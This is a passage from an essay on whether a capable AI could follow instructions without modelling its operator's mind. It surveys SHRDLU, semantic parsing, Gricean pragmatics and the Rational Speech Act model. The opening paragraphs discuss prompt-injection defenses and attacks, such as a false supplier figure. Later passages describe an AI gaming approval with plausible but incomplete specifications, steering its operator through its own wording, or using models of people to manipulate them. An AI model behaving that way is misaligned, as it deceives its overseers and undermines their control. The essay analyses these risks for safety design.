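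*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes more elaborate defenses of this kind. Some systems use a planner that reads the user's instructions but no outside text. Others track where each piece of information came from and block dangerous uses of it.

The genie could authenticate instructions by accepting only those that carry the operator's digital signature, which it can check without knowing anything about her. A signature can establish who gave an instruction, but not whether someone has deceived or threatened her. It also gives no protection against a distant simulator, which could make a simulated signature pass the genie's check.

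Someone also has to decide what the permissions should be. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that defenses outside the model can guarantee only that it follows a given policy, and raises the question of where that policy comes from. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) avoids writing a policy for each task by comparing the agent's behavior with what it would do without the injection, and counts whatever the injection adds as a breach. A genie that does the same few jobs for years needs this approach less, because its designers can write the policy once and inspect it.

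Permissions can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. In an example from *APEX* (2026), an AI has permission to answer an email, and the attacker controls only what the answer says. An AI also can't reject everything from untrusted sources, since it has to read a web page to summarize it. The alloy genie would face this problem if a supplier entered a false strength figure in the right box, because the figure would contain no instruction and break no rule.

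To catch such a lie, the genie doesn't need to understand why suppliers lie. It could record how often each supplier's figures proved wrong, which is a base rate and would probably belong to the approved class. But a supplier could report honestly on twenty small orders and lie about a large one, just as the inhabitants of Xu's simpler universe predict correctly until a decision matters, and the genie couldn't predict that lie from its record. It would do better to test a bar from every delivery before it casts anything.

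## Literal command interpreters, from SHRDLU to semantic parsing

The alloy genie has so far received its orders as numbers, but most operators would rather write sentences. Christiano doubted that an AI could follow orders in sentences well without predicting the person who gave them. Programs that come close to doing this have existed for more than fifty years. They translate an instruction into a formal expression and execute it, with almost no information about who typed it.

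### One command, step by step

Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) described SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated toy blocks with a simulated robot arm. A screen displayed the arm, table, box, blocks and pyramids. A user typed commands and questions in ordinary English, from a vocabulary of about 200 words, and SHRDLU took 5 to 20 seconds to process each one.

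The sample session begins with "Pick up a big red block", while a green block sits on the red one. SHRDLU handles the command in five steps.

1. The grammar identifies a command with the verb "pick up" and the object "a big red block".
2. Rules for meaning turn the object into a description. They start from the noun and add one condition at a time: it is a block, it is red, and it is big.
3. The command becomes a goal, written #PICKUP, applied to that description. Because the user wrote "a" block and not "the" block, SHRDLU leaves the choice to its planner, which prefers a block that is easy to get at.
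4. The planner works backward. To pick up the block, the hand must grasp it, and to grasp it, the top must be clear. So the planner first has to find a free space on the table and move the green block there. If a step proves impossible, the planner backs up and tries another way.
5. The finished plan is a list of three kinds of elementary action: moving the hand, grasping and letting go. Only now does the arm move. SHRDLU then prints "OK".

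None of these steps uses any fact about the user. SHRDLU records which goal each action served, so it can answer a series of "why" questions about a past move. The series ends at a special symbol, which SHRDLU prints as "because you asked me to", and it has no record of the user's reasons for asking.

Facts about the scene often settle what the speaker must have meant. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean to put a blue pyramid that is already on a block into the box, or to put the blue pyramid onto a block that is in the box. SHRDLU checks the scene, finds no blue pyramid on a block, and chooses the second reading.

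SHRDLU couldn't always resolve an ambiguity from the scene. When the user typed "grasp the pyramid" and there were three pyramids, it did nothing and replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant. When the user asked how many things were "on top of" green cubes, it offered a choice between things directly on the surface and things anywhere above. Winograd reasoned that a computer, like a human listener, can't read minds, so the obvious remedy is to ask the user.

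When a question has more than one reading, SHRDLU scores each one for plausibility. If one leads by a wide enough margin, SHRDLU answers that one. Otherwise it works out the answer under every reading and asks the user which they meant only if the answers differ. This is a sensible way to avoid unnecessary questions, and it requires no model of the user.

SHRDLU is less careful with commands than with questions. It tries the most plausible reading of a command first and, if that fails, the next, until one succeeds. The user may discover a wrong guess only after the arm has moved. A mistake does little harm with toy blocks, but foundry operators would want the system to ask more questions before acting than before answering.

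### What SHRDLU assumed about its user

SHRDLU contained a few assumptions about people. It represented the user by a single symbol, :FRIEND, and took "I" to mean that symbol whoever was typing. After the user typed "I like blocks which are not red", SHRDLU added a rule that :FRIEND likes something if it is a block and isn't red. It treated "nice" as a report of the speaker's tastes, so it recorded "the blue pyramid is nice" as :FRIEND liking the blue pyramid. These rules let it answer questions about the user's likes, but when it chose which block to pick up, it looked for the one that was easiest to use.

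SHRDLU's other assumptions were about how people talk. A pronoun such as "it" could refer to several things, so the program scored each candidate. The subject of the previous sentence scored higher than the object, and the sentence's main point of interest got an extra 200 points. Winograd called these values "fairly arbitrary but hopefully useful".

SHRDLU also assumed that people don't ask what they have just been told. In one exchange, it had just mentioned "the green pyramid" when the user asked, "What color is it?" SHRDLU took "it" to mean something else, because nobody would ask the color of a thing just described as green. If the user had asked about size, it would have chosen the green pyramid. For any ambiguous question, it took 500 points off a reading whose answer followed from the previous sentence and its reply, and 200 points off one whose answer had come up earlier in the conversation.

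A person would reach the same conclusion by thinking about what the speaker knows, while SHRDLU reaches it by subtraction. The rule is a human model in the broad sense, since it reflects how people choose their questions, but it is the same for every user and short enough for anyone to read in a line or two. Yudkowsky's approved class could easily include it.

### Turning sentences into formulas

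Semantic parsing is the first half of what SHRDLU did, the translation of a sentence into an expression that a machine can execute. Zettlemoyer and Collins (2012), in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, a paper they first presented in 2005, give this example:

what states border Texas → λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas)

The formula picks out every x such that x is a state and x borders Texas. A program can run it against a table of states and borders and print the matches.

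In their grammar, each word has a piece of formula and a type that specifies what it can combine with. "Borders" needs a noun phrase on its right and another on its left, and its formula is λx.λy. borders(y, x). In "Utah borders Idaho", it first combines with "Idaho" to give λy. borders(y, idaho), which is true of anything that borders Idaho. That combines with "Utah" to give borders(utah, idaho). Word order determines which state goes in which slot, and the calculation uses no information about the speaker.

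The idea was already in use around 1970. In *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, Woods (1977) looked back on LUNAR, a system that answered geologists' questions about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. LUNAR translated each question into a formula that was also a procedure, so the meaning of the question was the computation that would answer it. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the database listed aluminum as AL203 and those rocks as TYPEAS.

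In a 1971 demonstration, LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in its dictionary, and 10% because of serious problems in parsing or interpretation. Correcting the clerical errors might have raised the score to 90%. The geologists had no instructions about how to phrase their questions, but the demonstration included only questions about the contents of the database and left out comparisons, which LUNAR couldn't yet handle. LUNAR never got a full test in everyday use. Its final report, quoted in Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*, also ruled out questions that call for judgment, such as whether the moon has a hot core.

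Experts wrote the rules of SHRDLU and LUNAR by hand. In the 1990s, researchers began to build programs that learned from examples how to translate questions into formal queries, and GeoQuery became a standard test. According to the University of Texas at Austin, which distributes it, GeoQuery has about 800 facts about US geography and 880 questions, each paired with a formal query. CHILL, a program from 1996, learned to parse such questions but needed a ready-made dictionary that linked words to their meanings.

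Zettlemoyer and Collins's program learned most of the dictionary too. It started with place names from the database and some handwritten entries for common words such as "what". It was trained on 600 questions paired with formulas, but the pairs didn't show which word corresponded to which part of the formula. For each question, the program generated nearly 400 possible entries by pairing every run of words with every plausible piece of the formula. It kept only those used in the best-scoring parse, about five per question.

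On the other 280 questions, 96% of the translations it produced were completely correct, but it got only 79% of the questions right, mostly because it produced no translation for about 50 of them. Only about 9 got a wrong translation. This is a good pattern of errors for a genie, since refusing an order does less harm than carrying out the wrong one.

A program can also learn without being given the correct formulas. MacCartney provides a version of GeoQuery that pairs each question with only its answer. The program guesses a formula, runs it, and strengthens the rules behind the guess if the answer matches. In 2011, Percy Liang, Michael Jordan and Dan Klein reached about 91% accuracy on the 280 test questions with this kind of training.

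A program can give the right answer to a question it has translated wrongly. The answer to "What is the largest state that borders Oregon?" is California whether "largest" refers to area or to population, so a program can't learn from this example which one people mean. It can learn from "What is the largest state?", because the answer is Alaska by area and California by population. Whoever writes the answers has to choose between the two meanings, and some of these choices look odd. In MacCartney's version, the smallest state is the District of Columbia, which isn't a state, so a program that correctly answered "Rhode Island" would be marked wrong.

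### Robots, databases and proofs

A robot has no ready-made table of facts about its surroundings. In 2011, Stefanie Tellex and colleagues at MIT trained a system to follow commands for a robotic forklift, such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck". The system split each command into phrases, estimated how well each phrase matched particular objects, places and movements, and chose the combination that matched best overall. The training examples came from people who watched videos of a forklift and wrote commands for what they saw, so the system learned words like "near" and "onto" from how those people used them.

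Many current robot models go from instruction to movement without an intermediate formula. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, takes a camera image and an instruction and produces the robot's movements, encoded as if they were words. Gemini Robotics, from 2025, builds on the company's general Gemini model. Both started from models trained on huge amounts of human writing and pictures. When asked for a drink for someone who is tired, RT-2 picked an energy drink. SHRDLU would have needed a definition of "tired" and a rule connecting it to drinks, but RT-2 had already learned something about tired people from that training.

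For databases, the modern form of the task is text-to-SQL, translating a question into SQL, the language most databases accept. The Spider benchmark of 2018 tests programs on databases they haven't seen in training. BIRD, from 2023, uses larger and messier databases and supplies written hints for many questions, such as how to calculate a rate the question mentions. By 2025, nearly all the leading entries used large language models. Spider 2.0 uses databases like those in real companies, where one answer can require more than a hundred lines of SQL. In late 2024, an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 21% of its tasks, compared with about 91% on the original Spider. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gap is better evidence of how easy the older test was than of what AI can do now.

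These benchmarks usually run the program's query and a reference query and compare the results. The reference query is based on somebody's reading of the question, so success depends on matching that reading, whatever a particular user wanted. For example, "our best customers" could mean those who spend the most or those who order most often, and a program fails if it uses a different meaning from the reference query.

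Mathematics comes closest to giving an AI instructions it can follow without considering who wrote them. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a theorem's statement works as an instruction to prove it. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the proof. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the statement or what would impress them, so an AI can't get a bad proof accepted by pleasing someone. This makes formal problems attractive for training an AI that has no model of human minds.

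The statement can still be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is often summarized as saying that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no whole-number solutions when n is greater than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If someone forgets to require positive numbers and asks an AI to prove or disprove the statement, it can disprove it in a line, and the kernel will accept the disproof. Any mathematician would know that the question was about positive numbers. The kernel only checks the proof against the statement it is given, so a person has to make sure that the statement matches the intended question.

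Language models now write many such statements from ordinary mathematical prose. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system on a large collection of problems that a language model had translated. But people translated that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand, because a mistranslation would have made the proofs worthless.

### What literal interpreters lacked

Most of the hard cases in the literature on literal interpreters have causes other than the interpreter's ignorance of what people want.

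| Instruction or question | What the program would need to know | Would a model of the speaker help? |
|---|---|---|
| "Through which states does the Mississippi run" | How to link "through" to a verb at the other end of the sentence | No |
| A question about a "steeple" | What the word means | No |
| Someone puts a heavy book on a table "and it broke" | That a heavy book can break a table | No |
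| Councilmen refuse protesters a permit because "they feared violence" | How councilmen and protesters usually behave | No, but a model of people in general would |
| "Grasp the pyramid", with three in view | Which one the user has in mind | Yes, and so would a question |
| "What is the largest state?" | Whether the user cares about area or population | Yes, and so would a question |

Zettlemoyer and Collins' program couldn't handle the first case, and they thought such sentences were almost certainly a major cause of its missing answers. A few more grammar rules would have fixed it. In the second, SHRDLU didn't know the word "steeple". In the same session, the user defined it as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU then built one. The definition worked because SHRDLU already had the concepts of stacks, cubes and pyramids. Winograd explained that it couldn't have learned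 "face" this way, because it had no concept of a part of an object that isn't itself an object.

Interpreting the example of the book on the table requires knowledge of physics. If a butterfly's wing goes on the table instead, "it" refers to the wing. Neither case requires knowing anything about the speaker, so a behaviorist genie should handle such sentences very well.

The sentence about the councilmen is harder for a behaviorist genie. To work out who "they" are, a program must know that councilmen tend to favor law and order. If the sentence ends with "because they advocated revolution", "they" are the protesters. This is knowledge about the people in the sentence, not the person who wrote it. A genie with only crude models of people could misread text about people even if its operator spoke perfectly clearly. A genie that designs alloys would seldom meet such sentences, but one that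 had to read accident reports from the foundry would meet them often.

Only the last two cases depend on the speaker, and in both the program can ask. This works for SHRDLU because it can detect the ambiguity by counting three pyramids. A parser whose dictionary gives "largest" only one meaning can't detect that the word is ambiguous, so it will print "Alaska" without asking, even to someone planning where to open shops.

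Two other weaknesses are harder to see in a list of sentences. One is the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not on record as false. This worked for SHRDLU because it had complete information about the position of every block. When the user claimed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, it could reply that there had been only four. A foundry's records are never complete. If the operator tells a literal genie to use any crucible that has no cracks, and the genie treats a missing record of a crack as proof that there is none, it will use crucibles that nobody has inspected. This is a failure of world knowledge, and the usual fix is to let the program answer "unknown".

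The other is the unstated condition. To pick up the red block, SHRDLU moved the green one, which the user hadn't mentioned, to the table. Its rule for getting rid of an object was to put it on the table or, failing that, on anything else that would hold it. This was harmless because nothing in that world could break, burn or belong to someone. In a foundry, a robot following the same rule could put a ladle of molten metal on a wooden bench.

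Some of these conditions depend on physics. A genie that knows what molten metal does to wood can predict a fire, and a general rule against large side effects would then stop it from starting one. Other conditions depend on the operator. For example, she may not want the genie to use the last of the nickel because she has promised it to another customer, which the genie can't learn from metallurgy. The more an ordinary instruction depends on conditions of this second kind, the less a genie can rely on literal interpretation.

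The early systems' good results can't settle this question, because their designers chose subjects where it hardly came up. LUNAR's serious failures were all in parsing or interpretation, but its users were geologists asking for figures, which were the same whatever they planned to do with them. A system that also had to decide which figures were worth having would have needed to know more about the geologists.

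### Where the knowledge of people went

Literal interpreters still relied on knowledge about people, which their designers supplied in advance. Winograd knew how people use pronouns and encoded this as scores. SHRDLU also carried out a request that began "will you please", although it was phrased as a yes-or-no question. LUNAR accepted the sentence fragment "Analyses of strontium in plagioclase" as a request for a list. Somebody had to know what people want when they type such things. In GeoQuery, the same sort of knowledge is in the answers, where "largest" refers to area because the people who prepared the data took it that way.

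Knowledge in this form is much safer than a model that an AI builds for itself. It describes a convention that most speakers share, so it can't reveal that a particular engineer never checks the fatigue data. It doesn't grow while the program runs, and designers can read all of it.

It isn't automatically harmless, though. Suppose the user asks SHRDLU why it picked up a ball, and it replies that it did so to build a stack. If the user then asks "How did you do it?", SHRDLU takes "it" to mean picking up the ball, which the user mentioned last. If the user asks "How did you do that?", SHRDLU takes "that" to mean building the stack, which SHRDLU itself mentioned. The second rule lets the program's own words affect how it reads the next instruction. An alloy genie with this rule could end each report by mentioning its cheapest test, and an operator who typed "do that again" would get the cheap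 test. SHRDLU had no reason to exploit this, but an AI trained to keep costs down might drift into it without any model of the operator. The first rule avoids this problem because it depends only on what the user said. A designer who leaves out inputs that the AI controls, as the stop-button example suggested, would keep only the first rule.

Fixed conventions also shift work to the user. A user of SHRDLU soon learns which words the program accepts and how it interprets them, and phrases commands accordingly, so the program doesn't need a model of the user. Programmers do this work routinely, but Woods wanted to spare geologists from it and hoped they could phrase requests with negligible effort.

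Large language models have come close to giving people what he wanted, but they bring back the model of humans. A genie could use one to turn "an ordinary foundry can cast it" into a maximum pouring temperature and a list of permitted molds, then pass these to a planner that models only metallurgy. Like SHRDLU's planner, this one would have no model of people. But the language model would have learned from human writing what engineers usually mean, which of them tend to be careless, and what sort of specification looks reasonable to them. If its training had rewarded the operator's approval, it might write specifications that look right to her but omit a condition whose absence she would have to think hard to notice.

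She has a chance to catch this because she can read the formal expression before the system executes it. She can check a temperature, a strength and a list of molds in a few minutes, but she is unlikely to check a hundred lines of SQL as carefully. If a robot model turns her sentence directly into arm movements, she has nothing to read before the arm moves.

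## How much of an instruction depends on the speaker's mind

When a man at a fire calls for a pump, people don't bring him a bicycle pump, even though the word covers both kinds. They must be using more than the word's meaning. If they rely on a model of what he is thinking, a genie without such models will often fetch the wrong thing. But it may do quite well if the fire and the usual habits of speech are enough to identify the right pump.

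### Intention and convention

The philosopher Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, used the pump in arguing that meaning depends on intention. He held that to mean something is, roughly, to intend an utterance to affect a hearer by getting the hearer to recognize that intention. One policeman stops a car by standing in its way, and another by waving. Drivers would stop for the first whatever they thought he wanted, but they stop for the second only because they recognize that he wants them to. Only the wave therefore means something, and an order typed to a genie is like the wave in this respect.

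On this view, understanding an instruction always involves attributing an intention to someone, but it may not require knowing much about that person. Grice thought hearers presume that a speaker intends to convey what people normally convey with those words. If in doubt, they consider which reading suits a purpose the speaker obviously has. At a fire, that purpose would be the same whoever was shouting. He also held that only a speaker's primary intention belongs to the meaning. If the engineer orders an alloy so that she can take a contract from a rival, her order is just for the alloy, and the genie can understand it without knowing about the rival.

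Sometimes the speaker hasn't yet decided exactly what an instruction means. Grice noted that when we ask people what an unclear remark meant, their reply is occasionally more like a decision than a memory. The engineer who wrote "ordinary foundry" may never have considered whether that includes foundries with vacuum furnaces. A model of her could at best predict her decision, whereas asking her would get her to make it.

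Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone gave convention a much larger role in their 2015 book *Imagination and Convention*. Roberts quotes their claim in *Linguistic Convention and the Architecture of Interpretation* that listeners normally recover meanings by recognizing conventions, "not by reasoning about the speaker in any deeper sense". Harris explains in *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism* that they argue previously unnoticed conventions govern much of what philosophers had attributed to reasoning about intentions. Lepore and Stone emphasize principles of discourse coherence, which govern how sentences connect, in *Précis of Imagination and Convention*. If an operator writes, "Stop the furnace. The lining has cracked," a genie with a rule that the second sentence can give the reason for the first wouldn't have to consider what she was thinking.

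*Imagination and Convention*, a review of the book of the same name, contrasts two gestures. Anyone who knows the convention understands a touch of the fingers to the forearm, but when someone writhes and gazes to suggest an apocalypse, the audience has to work out what they intend. Orders in a foundry are mostly like the first gesture, understood by convention.

Simons (2018), in *Convention, Intention and the Conversational Record*, replies that evidence from how people acquire language supports Grice's view that intentions are more basic than conventions, and adds that Grice's theory already gave convention a role. This dispute is less important for designing a genie, because engineers can give it established conventions even if children must recognize intentions to learn their first words. Engineers would have a harder time if the genie had to learn new terms from how its operator used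 them.

### A hearer who considers the alternatives

The rational speech acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, can measure how much a simple model of the speaker adds to convention. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants to pick out one of them and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

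The model has three layers:

- A literal hearer, L₀, divides belief equally among the objects that the word fits.
- A speaker, S, chooses words by how well they would work on the literal hearer: S(word | object) ∝ L₀(object | word)^α. The number α measures how strongly the speaker favors the best word.
- A pragmatic hearer, L₁, reasons backward from the word to the object: L₁(object | word) ∝ P(object) × S(word | object), where P(object) is how likely the object seemed beforehand.

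Suppose α is 1, all three objects are equally likely beforehand, and every word takes the same effort to say. The speaker says "blue".

| Object | Literal hearer's belief | Chance that the speaker would say "blue" for it | Pragmatic hearer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 50% | 1/2 | 60% |
| Blue circle | 50% | 1/3 | 40% |
| Green square | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A speaker who wants the blue square can say "blue" or "square". Each would lead the literal hearer to it half the time, so the speaker uses them equally often. For the blue circle, "blue" works half the time but "circle" always works, so the speaker says "blue" 1/3 of the time and "circle" 2/3 of the time. When the pragmatic hearer hears "blue", the probability they assign to the blue square is therefore (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5. The speaker probably didn't want the circle, because "circle" would have been clearer.

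The speaker in this calculation wants only to be understood and believes only that the hearer takes words literally. On the scale from base rates to simulations, this is a very shallow model of beliefs and wants. The want and the belief are the same for everyone and never change. A designer could write the whole model on an index card, and a genie could not use it to predict whether its operator reads the fatigue data. It belongs in the approved class if any model of a speaker does.

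Knowledge of a particular person can enter through the two quantities that the example held fixed, α and how likely each shape was beforehand. If α is 4, the speaker nearly always picks the clearest word, and the hearer's belief in the square rises to 89%. If α stays as it was in the example but the circle was one and a half times as likely as the square beforehand, this offsets the evidence from the speaker's choice of word, and the hearer is back at 50%. If the circle was three times as likely, the hearer should choose it. A genie that learned from an operator's past orders that she usually wants circles would interpret "blue" better, but it would also have begun to model her. Its designers could prevent this by fixing both quantities for all operators and accepting some wrong guesses.

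A fixed α won't suit every speaker. *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) notes that experiments with children and adults support the model, but that critics think it overstates how rational speakers are. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) says that people use this kind of reasoning selectively and to different degrees. A speaker who says the first true word that comes to mind is as likely to say "blue" for the circle as for the square, so a hearer who gives the square a 60% probability is ten points too confident.

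Scontras and colleagues also describe richer versions, in which the hearer considers what the speaker knows or whether the speaker is being polite. Suppose an operator writes that the last batch was "mostly fine". To tell whether she is softening a complaint, the genie would have to estimate how much she dislikes giving offense, and that estimate would also help it manipulate her. Its designers could leave out this inference and ask operators to be blunt.

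### Literal and pragmatic assistants compared

Speakers can leave more unsaid when a task is longer. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compared assistants on 30 problems in a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. A person wants one of four colored gems, often behind locked doors, and a robot can help by collecting keys or unlocking doors. The robot sees the person's steps so far and one instruction, such as a request for a red key when there are three red keys.

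The pragmatic assistant, CLIPS, works in five steps.

1. It starts by treating all four gems as equally likely goals.
2. For each gem, it plans how the person and the robot could reach it together.
3. It estimates how likely the person's steps and words would be under each plan. A language model supplies the estimate for the words.
4. It raises the probability of the gems that best explain what it has seen and heard.
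5. It chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost, allowing for any doubt that remains about the goal.

The literal assistants used only the instruction and the layout. One picked at random among the objects that fitted the words, and the other followed the words as efficiently as possible. The researchers also tested versions of CLIPS that ignored either the person's steps or their words. They asked 100 people to choose the best ways to help in the same puzzle. In the table, precision is the share of an assistant's chosen actions that were right, and recall is the share of the right actions that it chose.

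| Assistant | Precision | Recall | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 97% | 97% | 1.00 |
| CLIPS, words only | 90% | 83% | 1.26 |
| CLIPS, steps only | 43% | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal, efficient | 65% | 54% | 1.55 |
| Literal, random | 58% | 47% | 1.54 |
| People | 83% | 85% | Not measured |

In another 25 problems, set in a simulated household, the assistant that took instructions literally made plans 48% longer than those of CLIPS. In one problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that this means three of each.

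Ignoring the speaker's mind probably hurts performance less in ordinary work than it did in these tests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems to cover ambiguous and incomplete instructions, and none of the assistants could ask a question. The researchers suggest adding that ability, since people ask when they are confused. Some of the errors also have little to do with minds. For example, an assistant could set the table correctly by following a rule of one fork per plate.

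The version that used only words is the most informative for a genie. It did not use the person's actions, but it assumed that the instruction came from a plan. In the puzzle, that assumption closed most of the gap between literal reading and full CLIPS. In the household, it raised recall from 70% to 96% but lowered precision slightly, to 59%, so there the assistant also needed to observe the person's actions.

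CLIPS has a crude model of people. It assumes that the person knows the layout, has no mistaken beliefs, wants one of a few listed goals and plans fairly well. It starts each problem afresh, without building up a profile of the person. It also doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the goal, because a robot that had been standing still might then infer that the person's plan didn't need any help. The rule from the stop-button example, which leaves out inputs the AI controls, would also require this. A designer should worry more about the language model, which learned from human writing, although CLIPS uses it only to score wording.

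In the puzzle, the assistant could replace all this inference with one question, "Which gem do you want?" If the four gems are equally likely, the answer provides two bits of information. An assistant that understands doors and keys can then usually work out which red key to fetch, as long as it assumes that the person will do their share of the plan.

### Whether language models use one skill for both

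A genie might use a language model to interpret its orders. Its designers would then want to know whether they could remove the model's ability to reason about minds without damaging its ability to handle pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on the speaker's aims and situation. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence that the two abilities share some mechanisms.

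They first tested 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its results on two general language tests did, which suggests that general ability alone doesn't explain the correlation.

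The researchers then disabled some of the units in 20 of the models. To find the units involved in theory of mind, they compared activity on matched sets of stories, such as false-belief stories and stories about a printed bus schedule that has gone out of date. Both kinds involve outdated information, but only the false-belief stories require the reader to track a belief. The researchers set to zero the units whose activity differed most between the matched sets, up to 1% of the total. This reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than disabling the same number of the least responsive units did. Accuracy on the general language tests did not clearly decline.

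The effect was modest, since removing the least responsive units caused about three quarters as much damage, on the study's statistical scale, as removing the theory-of-mind units. The data also didn't confirm a prediction that the damage would be greater for pragmatics than for general language. Removing the units that should have mattered most for pragmatics, which the researchers identified using stories about communicative intentions, didn't have the predicted effect. Removing some of the theory-of-mind units also hurt the models' ability to keep track of objects in a text, so this more basic ability may be part of what theory of mind and pragmatics share.

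If the result holds up, removing a language model's ability to reason about minds would probably also weaken its ability to understand indirect requests. That would be a problem for anyone trying to make a behaviorist genie by editing an existing language model. The result is much weaker evidence that every AI must combine the two skills. CLIPS handles many indirect requests with a separate model of the speaker that engineers can inspect, and Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that even people may sometimes use less demanding heuristics instead of reasoning about minds.

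### The argument from bits

Rohin Shah argues more generally that a useful AI must model people. People want only a tiny fraction of the things an AI could do. To select something from that fraction, the AI needs many bits of information about what people want, which it can't get by studying physics alone.

Suppose one in a trillion possible alloys would satisfy the engineer. Selecting a satisfactory one takes log₂(10¹²), or about 40 bits, of information. The table shows one way a genie might get that information.

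| Source | Example | Satisfactory alloys among those left | Bits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Rules out metals that crumble or won't solidify, which would be useless for any part | 1 in a billion | 10 |
| Full specification | Three numbers, each with 100 possible values | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Approved crude model | A standard list of metals that buyers avoid | About 1 in 32 | 5 |
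| Fixed protocol | Five yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the options | All of them | 5 |

Shah is right that the bits have to come from somewhere and that most of them concern what people want. Even the three numbers are part of a human model in the broad sense, because they carry information about the engineer's choices. But the numbers are about alloys, and none of the 40 bits describes how she judges a report or which pages she skips. The argument therefore counts against a ban on all information about people, but not against a behaviorist genie, which may use crude models.

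Kumar and Garrabrant recognized this difficulty for their stricter position in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They wrote that avoiding human models requires people, or systems that don't model people, to turn useful tasks into complete specifications that don't depend on people. They couldn't easily see how to automate this work, and added that explicit specifications usually omit something we care about. Even an abstract puzzle carries a little information about whoever set it.

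The designers should set the list of questions in advance, because a genie that chose its own could learn which wordings get the answers that make its work easier. After 1,000 orders with five answers each, the genie would have up to 5,000 bits about one engineer's judgments, which may be enough to reveal her habits. It could delete the answers after each order, but then she would have to repeat herself.

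Shah's argument is stronger when nobody can list the missing bits. Suppose a robot has to tidy a kitchen with 200 objects, each of which could go in 16 places. Specifying where everything goes takes 800 bits, and no one will answer 800 yes-or-no questions. A photograph of the kitchen as its owner likes it could supply nearly all of those bits at once, with no model of the owner's mind. But it wouldn't show what to do with a half-finished jigsaw puzzle on the table, and the owner may not have thought to mention it. Cases like this are behind Christiano's doubt about orders such as "do no harm".

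### Reading the directions on a toaster oven

Arbital's example of reading the directions on a toaster oven falls between the alloy and kitchen examples in how much the meaning depends on the speaker's mind. A genie could use physics and a few conventions to work out most of what the directions' writer meant.

Suppose the leaflet says to set the oven to 200 and doesn't give a unit. If the dial is marked in Celsius, the genie can get the unit from the dial. If the leaflet says to remove all packing before use, a genie that knows cardboard burns will look inside the oven as well as around it. If a misprint says to toast bread for 40 minutes, the genie can predict that the bread will burn. To recognize the mistake, it must also know that people use the oven to make toast, but this is a fact about the appliance and doesn't require a theory of the author. A single assumption, that the author wants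 the oven to work safely, covers all these cases. The same assumption applies to nearly every leaflet, so it could go in the approved class.

A warning never to leave the oven unattended is harder to interpret. Most owners would step away for a minute, and many would guess that the manufacturer was partly worried about lawsuits. A genie without a model of such motives would watch the oven the whole time, a misunderstanding that wastes time but does no harm. A genie should be more cautious when the literal reading is dangerous, for instance if the leaflet doesn't mention that the oven's door gets hot.

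### Five tasks

Tasks differ in how much an AI must know about the person giving the order and in how much it must know about everyone else.

| Task | What the AI must know about the person giving the order | What it must know about other people |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Nothing beyond a correct formal statement | Nothing |
| Find a molecule | The target and the limits on dose and cost | How bodies react to it |
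| Run a household kitchen | Many habits and dislikes, some never stated | The same for anyone else in the household |
| Design a transit system | How to weigh cost, speed and coverage | Where and when people travel |
| Negotiate a contract | What the person would give up, and in return for what | What the other side believes, wants and is hiding |

The proof and the molecule suit a behaviorist genie best. Shah gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of superhuman scientific work without human models. He would probably bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general that way, though. Whether a drug is safe for people depends mostly on chemistry and physiology. If someone has to judge how much nausea patients will put up with, doctors can do that and set a limit in the specification.

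Cooking a meal is physically simpler than making a molecule but much harder to specify. A genie could follow a written recipe and keep a list of allergies. It would do less well with "make something nice for my mother", because the answer depends on her tastes, on what the speaker thinks she likes and perhaps on a recent argument. The genie could fill some of these gaps by asking a few questions, but others would take so many that it would be as easy for the speaker to cook.

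Designing a transit system is more like designing the molecule than it seems. The system serves a million people, but the genie can predict their journeys from base rates, such as how many people travel between two districts at eight in the morning, without knowing why any of them is traveling. The hard choices are about values, such as whether to run a slow bus to a distant suburb or a faster train downtown. City officials can express some of these choices as numbers, perhaps by counting a minute of waiting as two minutes of riding. Kumar and Garrabrant doubted that anyone could specify a system for human use without modeling humans at all, and these numbers are a human model in the broad sense. This model is short enough for the officials to read and argue about.

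Negotiation is the worst case. A genie could sell scrap nickel without any insight into the buyer by accepting any offer above a fixed price. But to negotiate a supply contract with 30 clauses, it would have to guess which concessions matter to the other side and whether a threat to walk away is a bluff. It would also have to understand its own operator well enough to know what to trade. Any model good enough for this would also be good enough to manipulate both the operator and the other side. The operator would do better to negotiate herself and have the genie calculate what each offer would cost the foundry.

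## Ways of keeping human models out of a capable AI

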